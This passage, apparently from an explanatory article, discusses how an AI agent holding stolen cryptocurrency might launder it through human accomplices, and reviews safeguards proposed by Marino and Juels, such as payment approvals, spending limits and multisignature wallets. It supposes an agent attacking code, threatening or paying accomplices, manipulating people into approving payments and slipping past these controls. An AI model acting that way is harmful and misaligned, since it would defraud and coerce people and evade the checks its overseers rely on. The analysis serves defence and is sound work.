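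A human accomplice can pass an identity check using their own passport, but the exchange can still ask where the money came from. Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan, the couple who laundered the Bitfinex money, moved only 21% of the bitcoins, and much of that got stuck in exchange accounts when they couldn't satisfy the exchanges' requests for information.

The accomplice would also legally own the account. If that person kept the money, the agent couldn't go to court, and a smart contract can't force a bank to pay. Threats or further payments might persuade the accomplice to hand it over, but an agent that relied on them would face the same uncertainty about people's behavior that it avoided by attacking code.

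Marino and Juels also suggest that stablecoin issuers could ask for proof that a person had approved an unusual payment, for example with a face scan in a mobile app. They recommend spending limits and payments that need several signatures, which developers can build into an agent before giving it a wallet. None of these safeguards would restrain an agent that held stolen ether under its own key. Marino and Juels also warn that an agent might persuade a person to approve a payment without looking closely.
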